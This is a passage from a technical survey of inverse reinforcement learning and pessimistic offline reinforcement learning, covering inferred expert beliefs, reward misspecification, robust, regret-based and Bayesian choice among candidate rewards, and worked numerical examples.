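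The SERD experiments, however, assume that the expert's beliefs match the real transition probabilities, so the expert's choices are evidence about the environment. An expert who walks around a forest reveals that it is hard to cross, even if nobody enters it. On the test map, made from a satellite image, moves succeeded 80% of the time in the open and 30% of the time in forest. SERD needed far fewer demonstrations than two earlier methods to predict the expert's behaviour, and it also did better when the learned reward and transition model were transferred to a second map. But if the expert had overestimated the forest's difficulty, the same assumption would have put that error into the transition model.

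In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) allow a person's beliefs about the effects of their actions to differ from the real effects. They first watch the person perform tasks whose rewards are known, and find the beliefs that best explain the person's actions. They then use these beliefs to infer the reward in a new task. One known task is not enough, because a belief that every action leads straight to the target would explain anything the person does. Several tasks with different targets rule out this belief.

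In tests on a 7 × 7 grid, simulated users had mixed up the four movement keys. Standard IRL failed to recover the reward when it assumed that the users knew the keys, but succeeded when it used their inferred beliefs instead. A variant of SERD that estimated beliefs and reward together did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often, and their actions made more sense for a slower version of the game. When a program replaced each input with the action that would have the effect the player seemed to expect, they had significantly more landings and fewer crashes. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

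This shows that the inferred beliefs are useful, but not that the players held them. Nobody knows the players' true beliefs, and slow reactions could produce the same pattern. Reddy and colleagues point out that people may know how a system works but plan with a simpler model of it to save effort.

### Why trust in the expert produces caution

Wei and colleagues estimate reward and beliefs together, but add a term for how accurate they expect the beliefs to be. They maximise the average over the data of

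$$\log \hat\pi(a|s) + \lambda \log \hat p(s'|s,a),$$

where $\hat p$ is the expert's believed model and $\hat\pi$ the policy that follows from it and the reward. A large $\lambda$ means that the beliefs must match the recorded transitions closely. They found that this leads to robust policies, which perform well even though the data cover only part of the environment.

The running example shows how. Suppose nobody has tried $a_2$, and let $\hat q$ be the success rate that the expert expects. If the expert chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of their values, the probability of playing $a_1$ is

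$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\hat q - c}}.$$

For $c = 0.3$, this is 0.33 if $\hat q = 1$ and 0.57 if $\hat q = 0$. The expert always played $a_1$, so the best fit is $\hat q = 0$, which is the worst-case model for the detour. The accuracy term doesn't penalise this fit because the log has no transitions for $a_2$. In general, when $\lambda$ is large, the objective reduces to the expert's discounted reward in the data minus the value of the best policy in the believed model. Maximising it therefore lowers that value wherever the data allow, and a policy trained in the resulting model avoids untested actions.

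Wei and colleagues compared three values of $\lambda$ on a 5 × 5 grid with the goal in one corner. The lowest, 0.001, produced beliefs in impossible diagonal moves, mostly towards the goal, and gave high rewards to squares far from it. Values of 0.5 and 10 produced fewer such moves and placed the high rewards closer to the goal. The researchers also tested two versions of the method on three simulated robots with three datasets each. These versions beat all the other methods in six of the nine cases and came very close in two. They clearly lost in the remaining case, where the data covered little of the expert's behaviour, probably because planning for the worst case was too cautious.

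A robust policy doesn't require the right reward, and the method may not find that reward. In the formula above, the expert's behaviour depends only on the difference $\hat q - c$. An expert with $c = 0.3$ who expects a success rate of 0.1 behaves exactly like one with $c = 0.6$ who expects 0.4, so we can't tell them apart from any number of demonstrations of this task. But if both learned that $q$ is 0.5, the first would do better to take the detour and the second would not.

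Wei and colleagues say their accuracy term reduces this problem to some extent. It helps where the log contains transitions, because it fits the beliefs to them, but it cannot help with untried actions. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that a learner that looks for the simplest combination of reward and decision-making process always faces degenerate solutions.

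*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) accepts this ambiguity and studies which actions an agent could still take in a changed environment when its behaviour only partly reveals its model of the world. This applies the idea of a consistent set to beliefs.

### Small errors in the assumed link to behaviour

Most IRL methods assume that the expert is optimal, picks actions with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q^*(s,a))$ (Boltzmann rationality), or maximises the return plus a bonus for randomness (maximum causal entropy). Real people match none of these assumptions exactly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, analyse how far the inferred reward can then be from the true one.

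The distance between two rewards runs from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite order. To compute it, one removes the parts of each reward that never affect the ranking, rescales what is left to length 1, and takes half the Euclidean distance between the results.

A wrong value of $\beta$ does no harm on this scale, because it only multiplies the inferred reward by a constant. The same holds for the weight of the randomness bonus. For other errors, however small, Skalse and Abate prove that no useful limit on the distance exists:

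- **Observed behaviour.** If one action is better than another by 0.02, a Boltzmann-rational expert with $\beta = 1$ picks it 50.5% of the time. If it is worse by 0.02, the figure is 49.5%. Two opposite rewards thus produce almost the same behaviour.
- **The discount factor.** Add 95 to the reward for entering a state and subtract 100 from the reward for leaving it one step later. With $\gamma = 0.95$ the changes cancel out, but with $\gamma = 0.94$ the detour through that state gains 1.
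- **The dynamics.** Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. Adding 50 to the reward for reaching the first and subtracting 50 for the second changes nothing on average. If the first state's probability is really 0.49, the action loses 1.

Skalse and Abate show that excluding rewards close to zero, like those in the first example, is not enough, because a large reward can still consist almost entirely of parts that don't affect the ranking. The minimum size would have to apply to what is left after removing those parts.

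The last two examples use very large rewards, but rewards of ordinary size can also mislead when the assumed dynamics are far from the true ones. Skalse and Abate describe a grid where an agent on slippery ground moves straight ahead or diagonally to either side, each with probability 1/3. Suppose one reward gives 1 for any move with a rightward component, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move to the right. Both give 1 on average for trying to go right. On firm ground, where every move goes straight, the first gives 1 for going right and the second gives −1.

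These results are consistent with the smoothness bound of Metelli and colleagues, under which a small error in the transition probabilities moves the feasible set only slightly, because that bound concerns absolute differences and rewards between −1 and 1, while Skalse and Abate's distance rescales the rewards. Suppose that $q$ is 0.5, the learner thinks it is 0.49, and the candidate has $c = 0.495$. The detour is worth 0.005, but the learner thinks it is worth −0.005. This reverses the ranking of the two actions, but the noncompatibility is off by only 0.005. Small errors in the dynamics therefore don't undermine a score with a sensible threshold, as long as the rewards are bounded. This no longer holds if someone rescales the reward or uses it in another environment.

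The optimality assumption, on which the feasible set rests, is the least robust to misspecification. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that it tolerates none. This is partly because rewards with the same optimal policies can still rank other policies differently. A learner who reports the whole feasible set has already allowed for this ambiguity.

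These are all worst-case results, and typical errors may be smaller. Skalse and Abate cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

In 2026, Villin and colleagues found a favourable case by assuming that the expert acts as if pursuing a single reward close to the true one, whatever the dynamics. This covers experts who are slightly wrong about the goal or whose choices are more or less random than assumed. If the expert's inverse temperature is $r$ times the assumed one, the expert's loss is at most proportional to $(r-1)^2$. The assumption doesn't cover fixed mistaken beliefs. The expert who has $c = 0.3$ and always expects a success rate of 0.1 acts like a well-informed expert with $c = 0.7$ where $q$ is 0.5, but like one with $c = 1.1$ where $q$ is 0.9.

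A bad fit sometimes reveals that a behavioural model is wrong. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) fitted rewards, a temperature, a rate of random choices and a discount rate to 100 trajectories from a simulated driver with limited attention, but the fitted model could not capture the driver's behaviour.

But a wrong behavioural model may also fit perfectly. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out, the reward it implies is still well defined but need not be the agent's own. Adding conditions that make the reward unique doesn't change this. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports one such condition, that some known policy has an expected reward of zero in every state. Under a wrong behavioural model, this condition could single out the wrong reward.

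When the expert is suboptimal, widening the set of environment models does not always stop the learner from rejecting the true reward. Suppose the expert always reaches $s_1$ at the last step and picks $a_1$ there out of habit, although $a_2$ would give 0.1 more reward. No transition follows, so under the true reward the expert loses at least 0.1 in every environment model, and the learner rejects that reward however wide the set is. The learner can accept it only under a weaker assumption about the expert, such as a threshold $\Delta$ of at least 0.1.

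## Choosing a reward or a policy from the rewards that remain

Sorting usually leaves many rewards, but an agent can follow only one policy. If the expert is optimal, copying the expert in the same environment is optimal under the true reward, whichever of the remaining rewards that is. But in another environment, such as one where an action has different effects, the remaining rewards may have different optimal policies.

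In the log where $a_2$ led to $s_2$ in 50 of 200 tries, $q$ lies between 0.154 and 0.346, so the candidates with $c$ in that range are undecided. Suppose the agent then moves to a new environment where the detour is known to succeed 30% of the time. The agent should take the detour under a candidate with $c = 0.2$ but not under one with $c = 0.34$.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, compare data sources and tasks by the changes to the reward that do not affect them. If every reward that fits the data leads to the same decision, the agent can use any of them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that this condition fails if a single reward leads to a different decision, even if ignoring that reward would do almost no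 harm. When the condition fails, the agent needs a rule for choosing a reward or a policy.

### A deliberately low reward

One rule is to deliver a single reward and make it low on purpose wherever the data are thin. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, start from the formula that builds a feasible reward out of state values $V$ and penalties $A$. Their algorithm replaces the true transition probabilities with the observed shares and subtracts a further penalty $b$:

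$$\hat r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) - \sum_{s'} \hat p_h(s'|s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s') - A_h(s,a)\,\mathbb{1}[\text{expert not seen playing } a] - b_h(s,a).$$

Apart from a small term for the desired accuracy, the penalty is

$$b_h(s,a) = C\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{L\,\mathrm{Var}_{\hat p}(V_{h+1})}{n}} + \frac{HL}{n},\; H\right\},$$

where $n$ is the number of tries, $L$ collects the logarithmic factors and $C$ is a constant. The penalty shrinks as the log grows, and faster when the possible next states have similar values. An untried action gets the full penalty of $CH$.

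Let $r$ be the reward that the same $V$ and $A$ would give with the true probabilities. The penalty is large enough that, with high probability, $\hat r$ never exceeds $r$ for any triple. This is what makes later planning safe. If $\hat\pi$ is the best policy for $\hat r$, then

$$J(\pi^E; r) - J(\hat\pi; r) \;\leq\; J(\pi^E; r) - J(\hat\pi; \hat r) \;\leq\; J(\pi^E; r) - J(\pi^E; \hat r).$$

The first step holds because $\hat r$ is never above $r$, and the second because no policy beats $\hat\pi$ under $\hat r$. The expert is optimal under $r$, so the left side is the loss from planning with the estimate. The right side depends only on how far $\hat r$ falls below $r$ along the expert's path, so the estimate can be far too low elsewhere without weakening the bound. If it were too high for even one untried action, the agent might pursue a reward that doesn't exist.

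In the running example, let $V$ be 1 at $s_2$ and 0 elsewhere, set $A$ to 0, and use Hoeffding's margin of 0.096 as the penalty. The detour then gets a reward of $-0.25 - 0.096 = -0.346$, the highest reward that certainly fits. In the new environment the detour seems to lose 0.046, so the agent stays with $a_1$. The margin here becomes part of the reward, whereas PIRLO uses its margin to sort rewards.

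The guarantee requires a log that covers the expert's path. Zhao and colleagues express this through a concentrability coefficient $C^\star$, which bounds how much more often the expert visits each pair than the behavioural policy does:

$$\frac{1}{HS}\sum_{h,s,a} \frac{d_h^{\pi^E}(s,a)}{d_h^{\pi^b}(s,a)} \leq C^\star.$$

Here $d_h^\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ visits $s$ and plays $a$ at step $h$. The number of trajectories needed grows in proportion to $C^\star$. If the expert produced the log, $C^\star = 1$ is enough. If the behavioural policy visits the expert's state-action pairs a tenth as often, ten times the data may be needed, and if it never visits one of them, there is no guarantee. Lazzati and colleagues object to requiring a behavioural policy close to the expert's. Their objection matters most for exploratory logs, which are the ones useful for sorting rewards.

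A second weakness is that someone has to choose $V$ and $A$. The guarantee applies to the reward they produce, which may not be the expert's. Suppose the detour succeeds 40% of the time in the new environment. An agent with $c = 0.346$ takes it and expects to gain 0.054. If the expert's real cost is 0.8, the agent should instead expect to lose 0.4. The penalty protects against sampling error, but not against a wrong choice of $A$. Zhao and colleagues prove guarantees for new environments only when these are sufficiently similar to the original.

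### Guarding against the worst remaining reward

Another approach is to skip the single reward and look for a policy that does tolerably under all of them. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of remaining rewards, the agent can maximise its lowest return or minimise its greatest regret:

$$\max_\pi \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} J(\pi; r) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \min_\pi \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \big[J^*(r) - J(\pi; r)\big].$$

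The two can disagree. Suppose the agent in the new environment takes the detour with probability $x$, so that its return is $x(0.3 - c)$. The lowest return occurs at $c = 0.346$, and the agent avoids any loss by never taking the detour. But if $c$ is really 0.154, refusing costs 0.146. To minimise regret, the agent balances the two possible mistakes:

$$(1-x)(0.3 - 0.154) = x\,(0.346 - 0.3).$$

This gives $x \approx 0.76$ and a regret of at most 0.035. An agent that is not allowed to randomise would take the detour, with a regret of at most 0.046.

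Maximising the lowest return is flawed because its recommendation can depend on a constant that demonstrations don't determine. Adding a constant to a reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, but it can change which candidate gives the lowest return. For example, subtracting 1 from every first-step reward of the candidate with $c = 0.154$ makes that candidate always give the lowest return, and the rule then recommends the detour. Regret isn't affected because the constant cancels, but both rules still depend on the scale of the rewards.

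Syed and Schapire (2008), in *A game-theoretic approach to apprenticeship learning*, proposed an earlier version that compares the agent with the expert instead of the optimum:

$$\min_\pi \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \big[J(\pi^E; r) - J(\pi; r)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ contains all weighted averages of some known features, such as speed or distance from other cars. The problem is treated as a game in which an opponent picks the weights and the agent's score is its return minus the expert's. The algorithm plays this game repeatedly, shifting weight towards the features on which the agent compares worst with the expert. Copying the expert always scores 0, so with enough demonstrations the solution is nearly as good as the expert under every reward in $\mathcal{R}$.

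The chosen policy may also do much better than the expert. If the expert collects 0.3 of each of two features and another policy collects 0.4 and 0.5, that policy earns at least 0.1 more reward whatever the weights. This assumes that more of each feature is never bad. If a feature might be harmful, collecting more of it than the expert does could lower the reward, so the advantage is no longer guaranteed.

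The choice of comparison also affects how hard the problem is to solve. For a fixed policy, the return is linear in the reward, so comparing with the expert leads to a problem that standard methods can solve. But the optimal return $J^*(r)$ is a maximum of many linear functions, so finding the reward with the greatest regret means maximising a convex function. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point out in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that this is hard in general.

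The same idea works for tasks other than choosing a policy. In their robustness paper, Lazzati and Metelli minimise the worst-case loss for any given task and call the loss that remains the "uninformativeness" of the data for that task. In their experiment, a simulated person called Alice assigns values to three kinds of objects on a road. The task is to estimate how much more she likes a policy that always steers right than one that always steers left. The data are one demonstration and five comparisons of policies or trajectories, generated at random from her true values. They are consistent with any difference from −0.62 to 1.02, so they don't establish which policy she prefers. The best guess is the midpoint, 0.2, with an error of at most 0.82. The true difference was 0.39. Picking an arbitrary reward from those that fit the data could have doubled the worst-case error to 1.64.

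### Giving less weight to unlikely rewards

The worst reward in a set may be too implausible to take seriously. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) mentions an agent that avoids an unfamiliar patch of red floor because it could be lava. A learner that can assign a probability to each reward can guard against bad cases without basing its choice only on the most extreme one.

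Brown and Niekum (2017) use this idea to bound the loss of a given policy in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They sample rewards from a posterior distribution that favours rewards giving the demonstrated actions high Q-values. For each sampled reward, they compute the policy's loss relative to the optimum, then sort the losses. The value at risk is the 95th percentile of the loss, which the policy's loss exceeds with probability 5%. With 1,000 independent samples, the 961st smallest loss is a 95% confidence upper bound on the value at risk.

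They compare it with a worst-case bound. If the absolute feature weights must add up to 1, the worst reward puts all the weight on the feature where the policy differs most from the expert, so the bound equals that difference.

One experiment used both bounds to rank three policies in a driving simulator, given a single 100-step demonstration in which the driver changed lanes at random without hitting anyone. One policy drove safely but preferred the right lane, one stayed on the road but ignored other cars, and one tried to hit them. The figures are averages over 20 runs.

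| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound on loss | Value-at-risk bound on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, prefers right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranks the safe driver last. Collisions are rare compared with time spent in a lane, so the safe driver's largest difference from the demonstration is its preference for the right lane. The value-at-risk bound ranks the drivers correctly because rewards that depend only on lanes don't explain why the demonstrator avoided the other cars.

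The bound also needs few demonstrations. On 200 random grids with one demonstration each, the 95% version exceeded the true loss by 0.94 on average. A bound based on Syed and Schapire's analysis exceeded it by 142.59 on average and would need 23,146 demonstrations to come as close.

These gains come from the assumed link between rewards and behaviour. When a fifth of the demonstrator's actions were random and the method gave the demonstrations too much weight, the bound was often below the true loss. The sampler's draws are also correlated, but the confidence calculation treats them as independent, so it somewhat overstates the confidence. The sampler also has to solve a planning problem for every reward it samples.

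Brown and colleagues went on to choose policies this way. Their objective combines the average return with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst $1-\alpha$ share of outcomes. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) writes it as

$$\max_\pi\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_r[J(\pi;r)] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[J(\pi;r)]$$

and derives a version for continuous states and unknown dynamics. With known dynamics and finitely many states, it is a linear program.

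Suppose all values of $c$ between 0.154 and 0.346 are equally likely and $\alpha = 0.9$. The average cost is 0.25, and the average over the worst tenth is 0.336. With $\lambda = 1/2$, the agent acts as if the cost were 0.293, so a success rate of 0.3 is just enough for it to take the detour. Changing $\lambda$ can move the 0.293 threshold to any value between 0.25 and 0.336.

### Uncertain rewards and uncertain dynamics

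The methods so far assume that the agent knows the new environment. Its return is then the sum of all rewards, each multiplied by a known visit probability. The lowest return is easy to find for any convex set of rewards, however the set links different states, so Brown and colleagues don't need rectangularity. Unknown transition probabilities are harder to handle because they change the visit probabilities, and an error at one step carries over to all later ones.

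If the reward and the environment are both uncertain, the opponent picks both. The problem stays easy to solve when each triple's reward lies in its own interval, independent of everything else, and the set of models is (s,a)-rectangular. The lower recursion then uses the lowest reward and the worst next-state distribution for each triple.

Rewards inferred from demonstrations don't have this structure, because whether a reward fits depends on the environment. In the running example, a pair $(c, q)$ explains the expert only if $c \geq q$. Suppose the agent returns to the original environment, where $q$ is still unknown. An opponent who picks the two values separately can choose $c = 0.154$ and $q = 0.346$, so refusing the detour appears to lose up to 0.192. But no pair with $c < q$ explains the expert, and refusing loses nothing under any pair that does. Guarding against separate choices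 of $c$ and $q$ would therefore lead the agent to reject the expert's policy, even though it is optimal.

Keeping the link avoids this mistake, but the unknown rewards and unknown probabilities then constrain each other, much as in the bilinear program that PIRLO avoids. The link matters less if the new environment's dynamics are uncertain for reasons unrelated to the original log, such as wear in a different robot. The opponent can then choose the new dynamics independently of the reward it picks from the remaining set. In 2021, Viano and co-authors proposed a robust method for this kind of transfer. It plans for the worst transition model in a rectangular set around the new environment but doesn't guard against the worst reward.

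### Averaging over the remaining rewards

In the centroid paper, Lazzati and Metelli argue for using the average instead of the worst case. In one of their examples, rewards have no upper limit. An expert plays $a_1$ in a state $s_0$, and in the new environment $a_1$ keeps the agent in $s_0$ forever. One reward that fits the demonstration gives $k$ everywhere except in $s_0$, so staying loses an amount proportional to $k$. Another gives $k$ for playing $a_1$ in $s_0$, so leaving can lose an amount proportional to $k$. Since $k$ can be arbitrarily large, every policy has infinite worst-case regret, and minimizing worst-case regret gives no reason to prefer one over another.

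Limiting rewards to between −1 and 1 makes the regret finite, but the answer then depends on a limit that did not come from the data. Averaging needs a limit too, since equal weights on an unbounded set don't define an average. What it gains is simplicity. The policy with the lowest average regret minimises

$$\int_{\mathcal{R}} w(r)\,\big[J^*(r) - J(\pi;r)\big]\,dr,$$

where $w$ is the weight on each reward. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is linear in the reward. The agent can therefore average the rewards first and plan for the result, the centroid, as if it were the true reward.

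Even equal weights on all rewards between −1 and 1 favour some experts over others. Suppose that $a_1$ stays in $s_1$, $a_2$ leads to $s_2$, and the agent never leaves $s_2$. There are four deterministic policies, so neutral weights would make each optimal for a quarter of the rewards. With equal weights, the policy that always plays $a_1$ is optimal for only a sixth as the discount factor approaches 1.

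Lazzati and Metelli instead limit the state values $V$ and the penalties $A$ in the formula for feasible rewards, and spread the weight evenly within those limits. Every deterministic policy then gets the same weight, and the centroid is easy to derive. The values in $V$ are positive as often as negative, so they average to zero, and the transition probabilities drop out with them. The penalties average to half their maximum. After rescaling, the centroid is

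$$\bar r(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the expert plays } a \text{ in } s,\\ 0 & \text{if the expert visits } s \text{ but plays another action,}\\ 1/A & \text{if the expert never visits } s,\end{cases}$$

where $A$ in the last line is the number of actions. For an expert who values randomness, and who reaches every state, the centroid is $\log \pi^E(a|s)$.

Estimating it requires demonstrations but no behavioural log. If trajectories are at least as long as the number of states, the deterministic version is exactly right with probability $1-\delta$ after $\ln(N_E/\delta)/p_{\min}$ demonstrations, where $N_E$ is the number of states the expert visits and $p_{\min}$ is the probability that a trajectory includes the rarest of them. If the expert visits 50 states and the rarest appears in 1% of trajectories, 691 demonstrations give 95% confidence.

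The paper also considers a uniform distribution over transition models, but only to test the weights. On average over all models, equal weights on rewards between −1 and 1 treat all deterministic policies alike, because swapping the effects of two actions turns one policy's problem into the other's. This fails for the two models of randomising experts. The centroid for a deterministic expert needs no such averaging because its formula doesn't contain the transition probabilities, so every environment model in which the expert visits the same states gives the same centroid.

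That independence is also a weakness, because the centroid rewards repeating the expert's actions regardless of what they achieve. In the simulations, an expert on a 10 × 10 grid moved right for a few steps and stopped. In the new environment, the arrow actions worked in reverse. The resulting policies resembled ones built to match the expert's visit frequencies as closely as possible, except that they treated all visited states equally. Maps of the agents' behaviour show that the method replays the demonstrated actions where it can. Whether the expert would have wanted this depends on whether the expert meant to press "right" or to reach a particular cell.

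### Choosing a rule

The table applies the rules to the new environment, where the detour succeeds 30% of the time. The first column of results covers only the undecided candidates. The second also includes candidates with higher costs, up to 1, which remain possible because they certainly fit.

| Rule | $c$ from 0.154 to 0.346 | $c$ from 0.154 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Low reward with $A = 0$ | Stay | Stay |
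| Highest lowest return | Stay | Stay |
| Smallest greatest regret | Detour 76% of the time | Detour 17% of the time |
| Equal weights on all $c$ | Detour | Stay |
| Reward centroid | Stay | Stay |

Raising the cap increases the average cost from 0.25 to 0.577, which reverses the decision for equal weights. Ignoring costs above 0.346 would therefore require a separate reason to think the expert's cost is no higher than that.

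Under the centroid, staying is better at any success rate, because the expert's path earns 1 at each step, for a total of 2, while the detour earns at most 1. The centroid doesn't use the value of $s_2$, which is known to be 1 in this example. It is a reasonable default when nothing is known about the reward and the actions mean much the same in the new environment. When part of the reward is known, averaging over only the unknown part makes better use of the information, but the choice of weights then needs a justification.

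A deliberately low reward is a good choice when the log follows the expert closely and the user has good grounds for choosing $V$ and $A$. Maximising the lowest return makes sense when a mistake could be catastrophic, a safe alternative exists and the rewards have a meaningful zero. Brown and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should treat an unfamiliar object on the road as a hazard. A mistake is less dangerous when a vacuuming robot meets an unfamiliar floor pattern, and avoiding the pattern leaves that part of the floor dirty. Regret counts that loss, so it is the better criterion when too much caution is also a mistake, provided that outside knowledge limits how large the rewards can be.

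## Planning from logged data against a worst-case model

Suppose now that the agent knows the reward, because someone wrote it down or chose one of the remaining candidates, and is uncertain only about the environment. It has a fixed log, typically health records or recordings of human drivers, and cannot run experiments. Researchers call this problem offline reinforcement learning.

In the running example, let $c = 0.2$ and suppose the log again contains 50 successes in 200 tries of $a_2$, so $q$ lies between 0.154 and 0.346. The detour then returns between −0.046 and 0.146, with an estimate of 0.05, while $a_1$ returns 0. The agent should take the detour if it acts on the estimate or the upper bound, but not if it acts on the lower bound.

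### Why the estimated model misleads a planner

Planning as if the estimated transition probabilities were exact works badly when there are many actions with few tries each, because a planner that maximizes estimated return tends to choose actions whose estimates are too high. It works tolerably for one detour with 200 tries.

Suppose $s_0$ offers 20 different detours. Each costs 0.2 and succeeds 10% of the time, so each loses 0.1 on average, and the log contains five tries of each. A detour that succeeded at least twice in the log appears to gain at least 0.2 on average. There is an 82% chance that at least one of the 20 looks this good, in which case the planner takes a detour that actually loses 0.1 on average. With 100 such detours, this is almost certain.

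In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) call this problem spurious correlation. They distinguish it from intrinsic uncertainty, which arises when the log lacks the trajectories of the optimal policy. Better planning can remove spurious correlation but not intrinsic uncertainty.

Over a long horizon, a planner can combine many favourable model errors. In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) trained simulated robots in a learned model without a safeguard. The policies at first did about as well as those from earlier offline methods, but on several robots their real performance fell quickly after a few hundred improvement steps. According to the overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this danger is why offline methods that learn a model often use pessimism.

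### What pessimism guarantees

A pessimistic agent chooses the policy whose lowest return over the consistent set is highest:

$$\hat\pi \in \arg\max_\pi J^-(\pi), \qquad J^-(\pi) = \min_{p' \in \mathcal{P}} J(\pi; p').$$

For a rectangular set, the lower recursion finds this policy. In the example with 20 detours, a Hoeffding margin that covers all of them at once is 0.82 for a detour tried five times. Even if all five tries succeed, the lower limit is 0.18, which is less than the cost of 0.2, so the agent stays with $a_1$.

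The standard guarantee follows from the same two steps as the one for a deliberately low reward. Let $p$ be the true model and $\pi$ any policy we want to compare with. If the set contains $p$, then

$$J(\pi;p) - J(\hat\pi;p) \;\leq\; J(\pi;p) - J^-(\hat\pi) \;\leq\; J(\pi;p) - J^-(\pi).$$

This holds because $\hat\pi$ earns at least its worst-case return, and no other policy has a higher worst-case return. The agent's loss relative to a good policy therefore depends only on how precisely the log determines that policy's return.

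To see how this relates to coverage, compare the true and the worst-case value of $\pi$ at one step. They differ because the transition probabilities differ and because the values at the next step differ. Repeating the comparison for each later step gives

$$J(\pi;p) - J^-(\pi) = \sum_{h} \mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}\Big[\sum_{s'} \big(p_h - p_h^-\big)(s'|s_h,a_h)\, V_{h+1}^-(s')\Big],$$

where $p^-$ is the worst-case model for $\pi$. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the set consists of L1 balls with radius $b_h(s,a)$. Both models lie within $b$ of the observed shares, and the values of the next states differ by at most $H-h$, so the loss is at most

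$$\sum_h (H-h)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}\big[\min\{b_h(s_h,a_h),\,1\}\big].$$

The average covers only the triples that $\pi$ visits in the real environment. An untried triple among them can mean losing all the reward still to be earned. Suppose we add to the example a 21st detour that succeeds 40% of the time and has been tried 1,000 times. Its margin is 0.058, so the pessimistic agent loses at most 0.116 relative to taking this detour, however little data the log has on the other 20.

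No such bound holds for planning in the estimated model. The same argument leaves an error term for $\hat\pi$, and because planning favors policies whose values the model overestimates, we have to bound this term by its largest value over all policies. *Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2022) makes this comparison for one-step problems, where the bound without pessimism contains the largest uncertainty among all actions.

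Jin and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), which subtracts a penalty $b$ from each estimated action value. If the penalty is at least as large as the estimation error, each penalised value lies between 0 and $2b$ below the correct one, given the same values at the next step. The loss relative to the optimal policy $\pi^*$ is then at most

$$2\sum_h \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[b_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

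*False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the same bound for discounted rewards, with a factor $\gamma^t$ on the penalty at time $t$. The policy used to collect the log may change along the way, as long as all transitions come from the same environment.

For environments that are linear in known features, Jin and colleagues also show that no method can do better in the worst case, except by factors that depend on the number of features and the horizon. Pessimism removes the spurious correlation, but the intrinsic uncertainty remains. In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2025) describes coverage as the binding constraint in offline learning. If the log misses part of what the target policy does, no method can reliably improve towards that policy without further assumptions. The guarantee still holds relative to the best policy that the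 log covers.

### Lowest return or smallest regret

This optimality concerns how the loss grows with the size of the problem, so it leaves room for other rules to do better by a constant factor. The running example shows how large the difference can be:

| Action | Return if $q = 0.154$ | Return if $q = 0.25$ | Return if $q = 0.346$ | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.146 |
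| $a_2$ | −0.046 | 0.05 | 0.146 | 0.046 |

Maximising the lowest return selects $a_1$, because 0 is better than −0.046. The point estimate is higher for $a_2$, and minimising the greatest regret also selects $a_2$. The pessimistic choice can lose about three times as much return as $a_2$. This is consistent with the guarantee, which only limits the loss to twice the margin, or 0.192.

Every model here uses the same known reward, so maximising the lowest return avoids the earlier objection that it can depend on arbitrary constants in the candidate rewards. The choice between the two rules again depends on whether a missed gain counts as a harm.

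With one alternative and a symmetric range, the regret rule without randomisation agrees with the point estimate, since both take the detour whenever $c$ is below 0.25. They disagree about the 20 poorly tested detours. Two successes in five tries are consistent with any success rate from 0 to 1, so refusing all the detours risks missing a gain of 0.8. Taking one risks losing 0.2 when another would have gained 0.8, a regret of 1. The regret rule therefore also stays with $a_1$ and avoids the spurious correlation.

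Regret is harder to compute over many steps because two separate recursions may use different models, as in PIRLO's comparisons, and so give only an upper bound on regret. The methods below all maximize the worst-case return instead.

### An absorbing state for unknown pairs

Kidambi and colleagues' method, MOReL, divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair counts as known if the estimated next-state distribution is guaranteed to lie within $\alpha$ of the true one in total variation distance, which is half the L1 distance. The method keeps the estimated model for known pairs and sends every unknown pair to an added state called HALT, where the agent stays forever and receives a reward of $-\kappa$ at each step. It then plans in this modified model.

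If rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, $\kappa = R_{\max}$ and the log is very large, the loss relative to the optimal policy is at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T}\big],$$

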